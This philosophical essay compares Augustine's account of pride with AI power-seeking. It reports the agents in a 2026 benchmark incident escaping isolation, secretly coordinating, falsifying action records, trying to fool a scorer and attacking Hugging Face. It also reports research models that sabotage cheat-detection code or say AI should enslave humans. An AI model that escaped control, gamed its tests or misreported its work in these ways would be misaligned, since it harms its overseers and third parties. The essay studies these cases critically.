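In *Playing God*, Redding rejects the orthogonality thesis, an assumption behind many fears about AI. The thesis holds that intelligence can serve any goal, so a brilliant mind might be devoted to curing disease or to turning the universe into paperclips. Redding argues that Catholic and Orthodox theology denies this. He points to the Trinity, in which the three divine persons always act together for the same end, and quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who says that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it. Redding concludes that "intelligence itself is alignment".

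Redding himself raises an obvious counterexample from the tradition he appeals to. Christians have long described Satan as one of the greatest created minds, yet he turned away from God. Redding answers that Satan is not a superintelligence and is more like an animal, a virus or a parasite. He cites the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a sub-personal force, and Girard, who denied that Satan has any being of his own. He also cites Dante, whose Satan is a monster trapped in ice, beating his wings and gnawing on corpses.

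But Dante is describing what Satan has become. In the same canto he says that Satan was once as beautiful as he is now ugly, and that he raised his brows against his maker. Augustine agrees that evil is a kind of parasite, since it can exist only in something good. He doesn't say the same of the devil, whom he considers a creature with a good nature and a mind far above ours. Redding applies what Augustine says about evil to the one who does it.

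A better defence draws on Aquinas, who held that angels who see God as he is cannot turn away from him, and that the devil fell before he had that vision. Someone who agrees can say that perfect knowledge of the good always brings love of it, and that the devil's knowledge was very great but not perfect. This preserves the principle but offers little reassurance about AI, because if an angel's understanding was not enough to make it love the good, we have no reason to think that a machine's would be.

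Redding is right that Augustine doesn't think a will can be aimed at just anything. For Augustine, everyone who wills wants something at least partly good, and only God can satisfy a rational creature. But a creature can want real goods in a ruinous order without becoming less clever. If "true intelligence" means intelligence that loves the good, then Redding's thesis is true by definition, but a very capable system with bad aims could still kill people even though it wouldn't count as truly intelligent.

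He ends by advising us to raise AI systems in relationships of reason, communication and trust, because he expects values that engineers write in by hand to disappear over time. This may be good advice, but it fits poorly with his thesis that intelligence is enough to produce goodness. If that were true, it would hardly matter how we raised these systems.

### What a machine would need in order to fall

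To fall as the angel did, a machine would need a will, which for Augustine means the ability to consent to an impulse or refuse it. It would also need to know a good as something worth loving. A language model can write a sound essay on honesty, but so can a student who cheats, so the essay doesn't show that its writer cares about being honest. The machine would then have to turn away from the good it knew after holding to it, or at least after being able to hold to it.

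The last condition excludes much of what people call AI rebellion. If training gives a system a harmful goal from the beginning, and the system behaves well only while people are watching, it hasn't turned from anything. It resembles the devil of the Manichaeans, who was evil by nature and so, by Augustine's reasoning, could not have sinned.

Augustine could blame the angel alone for its fall because he believed God had made it without a flaw. No engineer can claim that about an AI system. If we describe an AI system's rebellion as the fall of an angel, we may therefore excuse its makers without examining what they did.

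We can't call a machine proud or guilty unless it has a will, knows a good and turns away from it, but it may still be dangerous. Augustine's account still implies that ability doesn't prove goodness, and we can still ask what the machine's makers and users love. Augustine told his readers not to look for an efficient cause in the angel's case, but if a machine has no will, its harmful behaviour has causes in its design, training or instructions, and engineers can look for them.

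## Does the overreach of AI systems look like pride?

An AI system might seek power without anything like pride, because power would help it do whatever people have asked. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Hobbes had already defined power as a means to some future good.

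Augustine's proud ruler wants mastery for its own sake. An agent that seeks mastery only as a means to another goal should behave differently, so we can ask whether an AI system's overreach resembles pride without first settling whether a machine has a will. Below, words like "want" refer to the goals that best explain what a system does, whether or not it cares about anything.

### Why almost any goal makes power useful

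Suppose a robot in an office block can carry one of two badges. The ordinary badge opens the rooms where it can fetch tea or coffee. The master badge opens those rooms and a third, where there is soup. We don't know which of the three the robot is after, so we treat them as equally likely. A robot that wants soup takes the master badge. A robot that wants tea or coffee can use either badge, so let it toss a coin. The chance that the robot takes the master badge is then

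1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

We can therefore predict that the robot will probably choose the badge that opens more doors, even though we don't know its errand or assume that it enjoys opening doors. If robots have to queue for the master badge, the tea and coffee robots won't bother, and the chance that the robot chooses it falls to one in three. By contrast, if a better battery raises the chance of success on every errand from 80 to 90 per cent, every robot has a reason to want it and to queue briefly for it. Money, energy and computing power may work like the battery for AI systems.

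The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed goals of this kind in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. The goals they proposed included survival, resources, better reasoning and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Survival is useful because a robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made power itself central to his argument that AI might disempower humanity. He thought power was useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

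### What follows if we know nothing about the goal

It is harder to show that agents would seek power than the robot example suggests. Tarsney (2025) tests the claim mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He imagines an agent that always picks the option with the best results on average, by its own ranking of outcomes. We know only that it prefers some outcomes to others, and we have no reason to think it favours any particular one.

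Tarsney treats power as the ability to influence what happens, and measures it by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. On the simplest of his four definitions of a wider range, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the other's options and more, as the master badge does. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. A second definition requires the range to widen in every direction, as it roughly does with the battery. When that requirement is met, the agent is almost certain to choose more power.

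In real choices, gaining some options usually means losing others, so Tarsney's other two definitions compare how wide the ranges of options are, whatever the options themselves. This makes it harder to predict what an agent will choose. Suppose one canteen serves a random drink that is usually tea. Another usually serves coffee and also lets customers raise the odds of coffee further. The second canteen offers more choice, but tea drinkers still go to the first, and the extra option attracts only coffee drinkers, who would have gone to the second anyway. On his third definition, the agent is at least as likely as not to choose more power, though the odds may be even. On the fourth, which again requires a wider range in every direction, the agent is more likely than not to do so.

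He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, which of two drinks machines gives a customer more useful control can depend on what she wants. Both machines offer the same three drinks. The first lets her rule out one drink, then serves one of the other two at random. The second serves her chosen drink three times in five and each of the others once in five. If she dislikes only soup, she always gets a drink she likes from the first machine, but 80 per cent of the time from the second. If she likes only tea, she gets it half the time from the first and 60 per cent of the time from the second.

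Absolute power is an exception. Anyone who could bring about any outcome with certainty could satisfy any preference, so every agent in Tarsney's model would value that position at least as highly as any other. He thinks near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, unless the agent already had good prospects or seeking that power would require too great a sacrifice. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems with a real chance of total control. It is much less useful for systems in a world like ours, where many parties check one another and a bid for power is risky.

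Pride is hardest to identify in the most dangerous cases, because Augustine's conqueror and an agent whose only goal is to finish a very large job might both try to seize total control. We would have to look for differences between them in smaller matters.

### Why useful things go unpursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals with the claim that they will therefore pursue it. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that AI threatens humanity requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

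Augustine could agree with most of this. Thorstad wants money but ranks it below his neighbour's welfare, which is close to Augustine's idea of ordered love.

Much of Thorstad's paper concerns a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They show that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either enter a room with many possible states or shut itself down, which leaves it in one state for ever. If we repeatedly shuffle the rewards among the states, the highest reward will land in the room more often than on the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues infer that agents would tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that they would also gather resources at others' expense.

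Thorstad replies that an agent could resist shutdown without trying to take over. He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the number of states determines what agents choose, most should choose Dreamland, and we could make them safe by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would see through this trick, then the number of states doesn't determine its choice.

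His best objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about the values it has. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. An AI system's values aren't random either, since engineers shape them through training. Those values may still be bad, but anyone predicting a grab for power needs evidence about how training works. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals.

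Thorstad is less convincing when he offers evidence that language models understand morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave good reasons. But Augustine distinguished knowing what is good from loving it, and an answer about an imaginary case is mainly evidence of knowledge.

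### Power to act and power over others

Another difference concerns the kind of power sought. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. Instrumental convergence is mainly about power to do things, which one person can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and her patients gain years to pursue their own plans. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over the toppings because the others are all so meek that they would give way to any suggestion.

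Power to do things can therefore sometimes be a common good in Augustine's sense, but domination can't, because it always requires someone to be dominated. Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over others, whatever the motive, while Augustine is mainly interested in the desire to dominate.

An AI system whose only goal was to get things done might still come to control people. Bales argues that control would let it use human labour and stop humans from shutting it down or building a rival. He notes that this argument works best for systems of middling ability, because a weak system couldn't control us and a very strong one might have little use for our work and face little threat from us. Even a system of middling ability might do better by paying people than by forcing them. A very strong system could still harm people in other ways, for instance by using up resources they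 need.

Augustine's proud man rules for a different reason. He can't bear to have equals, so he wants his subjects beneath him even after they become useless and harmless. The two motives should therefore lead to different conduct.

| | Power as a means | Lust for domination |
|---|---|---|
| Is power a final or an instrumental goal? | Instrumental | Final |
| Does the desire stop when the task is done? | Yes, if the task has an end and nothing threatens the result | No |
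| Is equality acceptable? | Yes, if the task goes just as well | No |
| Would the agent give up its task to keep control? | No, unless it expects to need the control for the task later | Yes |

The second row applies only to tasks that have an end. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that must advise on a single trade within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The second system never finishes, so from outside it might look as restless as Augustine's conqueror, but its restlessness would come from the instruction somebody gave it.

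A means can also turn into an end. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. This is a mechanical version of Augustine's miser, who enjoys the money he ought to use. Training could presumably turn control into an end in the same way, if a system often did well when it had more access and came to seek access for its own sake. Such a system would belong in the right-hand column on the first row but not necessarily on the third, because an agent that collects keys need not mind how many anyone else has. To show something like the lust for domination, we would need evidence that a system objected to having equals.

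These differences suggest a series of tests. Testers could first give a system a small task with a clear end and an easy, legitimate way to do it, while leaving some extra access within its reach. If the system wants power as a means, it should ignore access it doesn't need and, once the work is safely finished, stop using any access it took. Next, testers could ask it to share control with a person in a way that doesn't slow the work. If it refuses, the reason may be that it distrusts the person, so the testers should try again with a partner that can't interfere. Finally, they could set a task that the system can complete only by handing back its control. If it chooses to keep control and fail, it wants control for something other than the task.

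The tests have to measure what the system does, since its statements about power may only repeat its training text. They also have to be hard to recognise as tests, because a system that wanted to rule might share control while it thought somebody was watching.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

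OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' conduct. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

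In the benchmark, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in this way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in the answers they had.

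Fortune (2026) gave a slightly different motive in July, reporting that the models had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The August investigation, which had far more material, found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. In both accounts, the agents sought access in order to score well on the test.

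The agents' treatment of one another also fits this motive. One agent became an important organiser, sending hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Its share fell from roughly a fifth to a twentieth as other coordinators became active, and it wrote in its reasoning that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything". The agents also developed rules for vetoing one another's plans and managing shared equipment. They are closer to Augustine's gang of robbers, with its leaders and agreed rules, than to Romulus, who could not share a city with his brother. This shows only that the agents tolerated one another as partners, since nobody offered them a partnership with human beings.

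Some agents helped the group by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. Recruiters among the agents pressed them to do this by pointing out that they had already seen a forbidden answer and so had no score to lose. This is the opposite of abandoning a task to keep control. The simple picture of an agent pursuing its own goal doesn't fully explain it either, though one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that some of the agents' training had taught them to cooperate with other agents.

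We don't know whether the agents would have stopped if they had succeeded, because they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer. But many runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main organisers the investigators identified, so the drop is only weak evidence that the desire depended on the task.

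Overall, the agents look more like workers who will do almost anything to get a good mark. In Augustine's terms, they treated the score, which was only supposed to measure skill, as the thing worth having. That is a kind of disorder, but he didn't think every disordered choice was proud. Unlike Adam and Eve, whose one command was easy to keep, many of these agents had orders they could not carry out, so they were under a kind of pressure that Augustine left out of the angel's story.

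The attack was still serious. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot". The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and most of them joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours, more than nine in ten took part. This gives us less reason to be reassured, as Thorstad is, by a model's good answers about right and wrong. But the agents did nothing to suggest that they wanted to rule humanity.

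#### The agent that refused

At least one agent declined to take part. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation* quotes a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning, in which it called the attack malicious, and suggests that people honour such agents by name.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single model. The agent that refused may therefore have had the same "nature" as hundreds that joined, which recalls Augustine's two men who feel the same temptation. But the agents had different tasks and had read different messages, and a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Van Inwagen imagined God replaying Alice's decision a thousand times. Engineers can actually restart a copy of the agent from the same point and count how often it refuses. From the count they could estimate how likely a refusal was, but they could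 not tell whether the agent had consented to anything in Augustine's sense.

### What a report on motive can establish

Wijk and colleagues had a kind of evidence that nobody has for Tullus Hostilius, because these models write out their reasoning as they work. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions that included this reasoning. The agents tried hard to falsify the record of what they had done but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning for show. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

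Written reasoning can still leave out part of what produced an action. A man who explains why he wants a promotion may mention the salary and leave out the pleasure of giving orders, perhaps because he hasn't noticed it. The agents' reasoning is good evidence that they were thinking about the scorer, but weaker evidence that nothing else in their training inclined them to gather access.

The investigators also couldn't read all the material themselves during their six days at OpenAI, so they relied on AI agents to analyse much of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so its summaries may be too favourable, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say the report notes any removal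 that was important to their conclusions.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Yet CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the attack, and OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after 13 July. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. We would need to answer both questions to know what goals these models generally have. The report's evidence does support the claim that the main purpose of this one attack was to learn about the scorer, and supports it well.

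### Pride learned from human writing

An AI system could also pick up something like pride from us. Language models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and human writing is full of conquerors, boasters, and machines that turn on their makers. In Čapek's play, the robot Radius concludes from books that one must dominate to be human.

Jan Betley and colleagues found something like this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), though they weren't trying to teach a model pride. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without saying so. The examples weren't about power or the relations between humans and machines. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, including its views on humans and AI and what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about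 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. Some of the retrained model's answers said that AI should enslave human beings.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code, but the user in the training examples asked for it for use in a computer security class. That model didn't develop the same broad misalignment. They also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase, and its other bad answers appeared mainly when that phrase was present.

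Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. Researchers at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's earlier behaviour.

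A study by Anthropic, another AI company, is closer to what happened in July. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tests. The model then behaved badly in other ways, and when they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared. This is a reason to worry about agents that learn to cheat a scorer, even if they start out wanting only the score.

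*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether stories about rogue AI make models worse. They trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then gave them scenarios in which an AI had to choose between a good action and a bad one. Models trained on an ordinary mixture chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Adding more text about AI systems behaving badly raised this to about half, and adding text about AI systems behaving well lowered it to 9 per cent. Later training of the kind that turns a model into a helpful assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

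Stories about rogue AI seem to have some effect, but in this experiment good examples made far more difference than additional bad ones. The models were small by current standards, and picking an action in a written scenario is much easier than carrying it out, so the results don't show that a large commercial model behaves badly because its training data included *Frankenstein*.

#### Does one disordered love spread?

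Augustine thought that a disordered love could affect a whole life. Emergent misalignment looks similar, since training a model in one narrow fault changes its answers on unrelated subjects. The parallel is even closer when two experiments with equally flawed code are compared. In one, the model learned to give the code to unsuspecting users, and in the other, to users who had asked for it for a security class. Only the first model became misaligned on other subjects. This fits Augustine's view that the fault lies in what a person wants rather than in the things he uses.

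The likeness also fails because Augustine has pride come first and lead to particular sins, while these models started with a particular kind of bad conduct and talked of ruling humans afterwards. Augustine did think that conduct could shape character. In Book VIII of the *Confessions*, he writes that serving a lust produces a habit, which becomes a necessity if one doesn't resist it. But that explains how a sinner becomes trapped in his own sin, and it doesn't explain why one kind of bad conduct would lead to talk of ruling humans.

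OpenAI's finding about dubious characters suggests a better explanation. In human writing, people who secretly harm those they are helping often turn out to be villains, and villains often want to rule the world. A model trained to cause this kind of secret harm may start to show a villain's other traits as well. It would then be imitating proud human beings, whereas Augustine's proud creature imitates God. The way the fault spreads is also closer to the view of his opponents, the Pelagians, who held that Adam harmed his descendants by setting a bad example. Augustine insisted that they inherited Adam's sin by birth.

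The model in Betley's experiment may have been playing a role, as an actor can play Nero without wanting an empire. It gave acceptable answers most of the time, and one of the questions invited it to imagine ruling the world. To learn whether it had anything like a lust for domination, researchers would have to test whether it refused to share control, or abandoned a task to keep control. Even an imitation could be dangerous if the model had real access to computers, because carrying out a villain's plans does the same damage whether or not the model enjoys it.

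The overreach of AI systems may also be much easier to correct than pride. OpenAI needed a few hundred examples to correct the model it studied, whereas Augustine believed that no one could be rid of pride without God's help.

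## Humility, and what keeps a good will good

Augustine's remedy for pride is humility, which he thinks must come from God, because people who believed they had made themselves humble would have something new to be proud of. Being humble, for him, means accepting that one's existence and any goodness one has are received from God. He often quoted Paul's question to the Corinthians, "What do you have that you did not receive?"

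Humility doesn't require a low opinion of one's abilities. If a swimmer who has just broken a record says she is slow, she is saying something false. She can know exactly how fast she is and still be humble if she remembers who taught her and that she did nothing to earn her lungs. Augustine thinks gifted people need humility more than others do. In *Of Holy Virginity* (Bibliothek der Kirchenväter), a work about women who had vowed celibacy, he repeats a line from Sirach that tells the great to humble themselves in proportion to their greatness. He explains that people with the most to be proud of are most at risk of pride. He doesn't want them to feign humility, which he considers a greater pride.

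Humble people can also hold high positions, and Augustine thinks a good ruler treats his office as a service. In a sermon on John's gospel, he discusses the crowd that wanted to seize Jesus and make him king. He has Jesus tell them that they love elevation and will reach it, but only by following him through humility. In *City of God* XXII.30, Augustine writes that even heaven has ranks, but nobody there envies those above him or wants a rank he has not been given, just as a finger doesn't want to be an eye.

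### Pride in good works

A student called Dioscorus sent Augustine a list of questions about Cicero, and part of Augustine's reply, Letter 118 in *Letters of St. Augustin*, is about humility. Augustine recalls an orator who, when asked for the first, second and third rules of eloquence, answered "delivery" each time. Augustine would likewise answer "humility" every time someone asked him for the rules of Christianity. He thinks humility has to come before, during and after every good action, because pride, unlike other vices, is a danger even when we are doing right.

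Augustine gives an example in Letter 211, to a community of nuns. A rich woman who gives her fortune to the convent may become prouder of sharing it than she would have been of spending it on herself. A poor woman may be proud of living as the equal of women she wouldn't have dared to approach outside. He writes that other sins lead people to do bad works, but pride "lurks even in good works" and undoes them. The Rule for monks, in Villanova University's translation, contains the same warning in nearly the same words.

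Nobody can escape pride simply by trying harder. A man who notices that he is proud of his generosity and corrects himself may then be pleased with himself for noticing. If he accepts that his humility is also a gift from God, he has less reason to admire himself for it. But Augustine warns that someone who credits God for everything may still start to despise people who have received less, like the Pharisee in Jesus's parable, who thanked God for his virtues and looked down on a tax collector.

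Augustine still thinks advice, correction and failure help. In *On Rebuke and Grace*, he discusses a psalmist who told himself in prosperous times that he would never be moved. God turned away for a while, and the man learned that the strength he had relied on wasn't his own. Augustine also tells Christians to keep rebuking one another, because they can't know whom God will help through it.

### Were the pagans' virtues vices?

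Augustine is harsh even about the virtues of people who didn't worship his God. In XIX.25, he says that virtues which people want only for their own sake are "inflated with pride" and count as vices. He argues that just as flesh gets its life from something above it, human beings get a happy life from something above them. A person who treats his own virtue as the highest good is therefore looking for happiness in the wrong place. Later writers summed up this view by calling pagan virtues "splendid vices", though Augustine never used the phrase.

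It seems absurd and unfair to call the virtue of a pagan like Regulus a vice, and Augustine himself praises him in Book I of the *City of God*. Regulus was a Roman general whom the Carthaginians captured and sent to Rome to arrange an exchange of prisoners. He advised the senate to refuse, then kept his oath to return to Carthage, where he died under torture.

Augustine can reply that he is judging what people finally aim at, and that an act may be admirable even if its aim falls short. He also doesn't treat all pagans as morally equal. He says that the love of praise at least restrained the early Romans from worse vices. According to the heading of V.16 in Schlabach's selection, the Romans' virtues are useful examples for citizens of the heavenly city.

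This reply works for Romans who wanted glory, and perhaps for Stoics who thought their own virtue was enough to make them happy. But it doesn't work for a nurse with no religious belief who sits up all night with a dying man because he is frightened, without admiring her own compassion or even thinking about it. Her end is the patient, not herself, so she isn't proud by Augustine's own definition. Augustine could say that she still fails to give God his due, but that would be a different fault from pride, and only someone who believes in God would call it a fault.

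### Why some angels stood

Augustine ends XIX.25 by saying that the same is true of every heavenly power, so even the good angels can't be the source of their own goodness. He had argued for this in XII.9. Suppose they existed for a time without a good will and then produced one. If they did so without willing it, it wasn't their doing. If they willed it with a bad will, a bad will produced a good one, which he thinks impossible. And if they willed it with a good will, they already had one. Augustine concludes that God gave the angels their good will in the same act that created them.

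The angels who fell also started out good, so this doesn't explain why only some angels stayed good. Augustine offers two possibilities. The angels who fell may have received less of "the grace of the divine love" than the others. Or all of them may have begun equally good, and when some fell by their own evil will, the others received more help and became certain they would never fall.

O'Neill (2016), in *aequales angelis sunt*, explains that an unequal start is a problem because it makes the loyal angels less admirable and the rebels less guilty. If a school gives one pupil a private tutor and leaves her classmate to manage alone, we won't think much of a prize for the first or a punishment for the second. It would be fairer if the extra help came only after the fall, as a reward, but that couldn't explain why the good angels stood, because they had already done so. Earlier help could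 explain their loyalty, but the start would again be unequal.

Augustine later held that the good angels received their assurance as a reward. This favours the fairer possibility, that they began with the same uncertainty as the angels who fell, since they could hardly have earned an assurance they already had. In *On Rebuke and Grace* he says that the good angels stood by the same free will by which the others fell, though O'Neill thinks he does not say there whether both groups began equally uncertain.

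Augustine also says that if any angel had lacked the help it needed to stand, its fall would not have been its own fault. He thus makes adequate help a condition of blame. Similarly, a school can fairly fail a pupil who had a competent teacher and enough time, even if another pupil had a tutor, but she may still ask why the school didn't find her one. Augustine faces a similar question about why God enables some believers and not others to remain faithful until death. He says he does not know, and asks his readers to accept the same ignorance without complaint. His answer is honest, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, since an unjust king could ask the same of his subjects.

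The good angels therefore deserve some credit for staying good when others fell, but less than one might expect, because they did not create what keeps them good.

### Two kinds of freedom

Adam and the angels began with the ability not to sin, but they could also sin, whereas the saints in heaven will be unable to sin. In *On Rebuke and Grace*, Augustine explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of help. Food is an example of the first, because we can't live without it, but it won't keep a man alive if he refuses to eat. God gave Adam this kind of help. Adam couldn't have remained good without it, but he was free to abandon it. Happiness is an example of the second kind, because anyone who receives it is happy at once. The saints receive perseverance in this way, so they do persevere.

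Augustine considers the saints' inability to sin a greater freedom than Adam's, even though someone who can do either of two things seems freer than someone who can do only one. He answers that God cannot sin either, yet is free. He also thinks that wanting to sin is a kind of captivity, from which the saints have escaped. Suppose a man who has given up gambling has to force himself past a betting shop every morning, while his sister has never wanted to go in. His struggle gives him no freedom that she lacks.

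The saints cannot sin because they take what Augustine calls "unfailing delight in not sinning". Their inability is like that of the sister, who doesn't want to gamble. If the man's family locked him in his room, he couldn't gamble either, but he would still want to. God is unable to sin by nature, but the saints receive this inability from him, so it gives them no grounds for pride.

A critic may ask why God didn't make everyone unable to sin from the start, since Augustine considers that the greater freedom. In the *City of God* Augustine says that the lesser freedom, being able not to sin, suits creatures who are earning a reward, and the greater suits those who are enjoying one. In *On Rebuke and Grace* he adds that God wanted to show first what free will could do, and then what grace could do. This seems a weak reason for allowing so much misery, especially if people lose nothing of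 value when they become unable to sin.

Augustine also compares Adam with the Christian martyrs. Adam had a sound will and every comfort, and nobody was threatening him, yet he fell. The martyrs inherited damaged wills but stood firm under torture, because God had given them stronger help. If Augustine is right, an untested, unsupported good will is not secure. Passing a test may show how much support the will has, but it doesn't make the will secure, because the support is what keeps it good.

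### Drexel's angel

People who build AI systems similarly worry that a system that is aligned today might change or meet a situation nobody prepared it for. In his *Washington Post* column *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, Drexel suggests that the labs should look to religion. He wants them to build something like the angel Gabriel, more intelligent and powerful than humans but sent to serve them. He proposes that engineers try to hardwire a version of original sin into their models, including scepticism about their own apparently good intentions. He also thinks the Hindu idea of dharma could bind a system to its proper duties and restrain it from seeking power.

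Augustine would recognise the suspicion of good intentions from his warnings about good works. But an angel isn't a safe model to copy. O'Neill points out that in Anselm's account Lucifer and Gabriel began in the same condition, so an engineer who copied Gabriel as God first made him would have copied Lucifer too. Gabriel is safe because of what he received afterwards, and Drexel doesn't say what would make a machine safe in the same way.

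Drexel's evidence is mostly about people. He says that religious commitment does better than secular programmes at increasing charitable giving and volunteering, and at reducing drug addiction and repeat offending. Professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues, and one study found them slightly less likely to pay their conference fees. But religious people usually have congregations, habits and friends who notice when they go wrong, and a model given the same scriptures has none of these. His evidence about machines comes from working papers by Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence. Drexel says they show that giving a model scripture raises its scores for moral reasoning, but those scores measure something closer to knowledge of the good than to love of it. None of this evidence tests whether a model can learn to distrust its own motives, or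 whether it would behave better if it did.

Training might easily teach a model to sound humble without changing how it acts. The model could learn to add "I may be biased" to every plan and then carry the plan out unchanged. Testers could check for this by giving it a task in which it would help people by slightly exceeding its permissions, with instructions that don't mention humility or motives. If the model's suspicion of itself affects its actions, it should stop and ask. It should also accept a refusal even when it is confident that its plan was good. Testers would also need to check for too much suspicion, because a model that distrusts all its good intentions may also distrust its intention to accept correction.

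### A machine that believes someone is watching

In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes a belief system for machines called Simulation Theology. He starts from evidence that AI models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. A model that believed it was always under observation might therefore have no occasion to misbehave.

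In Simulation Theology, our universe is a computer simulation. A "Higher-Level Optimizer" outside it runs the simulation to collect training data from human lives, much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds. The AI has three reasons to treat people well: humanity is the world's purpose, the AI depends on humanity for its survival because it exists only as long as the simulation runs, and the Optimizer sees everything the AI does. The data are useful only if people live freely and in varied ways, so the AI must not control them, even for their own good.

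Habdank expresses the deterrent as a formula. A harmful plan is irrational for the AI whenever

p × q × L > G,

where p is how likely the AI thinks it is that Simulation Theology is true, q is the chance that the plan would make the Optimizer intervene or end the simulation, L is what the AI would lose, and G is what it would gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 0.02, L is 10,000 and G is 15. If the AI gives the theory a 10 per cent chance of being true, the left side is 20 and the plan isn't worth the risk. If its belief drops to 5 per cent, the left side is 10 and the plan pays. Habdank argues that the AI can't know q and has so much to lose that even moderate belief may be enough. He accepts that an AI which doesn't believe the theory won't be deterred by it.

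On this calculation, the AI behaves well because of what might happen if it didn't. Augustine would call that obedience under threat. The letter of James, which he accepted as scripture, says that the demons believe in God and tremble. In Augustine's account, the first angel also had versions of all three of Habdank's reasons. He knew the good for which God had made him, his happiness depended on God, and God could see him, but he still fell.

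Habdank doesn't want to rely on fear. He says purpose should come first, with deterrence as a backstop, and that L can include the loss of humanity if the AI cares about it. One part of his proposal resembles humility. No agent inside the simulation can know what the Optimizer finally wants, so the AI may never claim the Optimizer's authority for anything, however capable it becomes. Habdank also wants the AI to accept legitimate decisions to shut it down, which is consistent with the rest of his proposal because switching off one system doesn't end the simulation.

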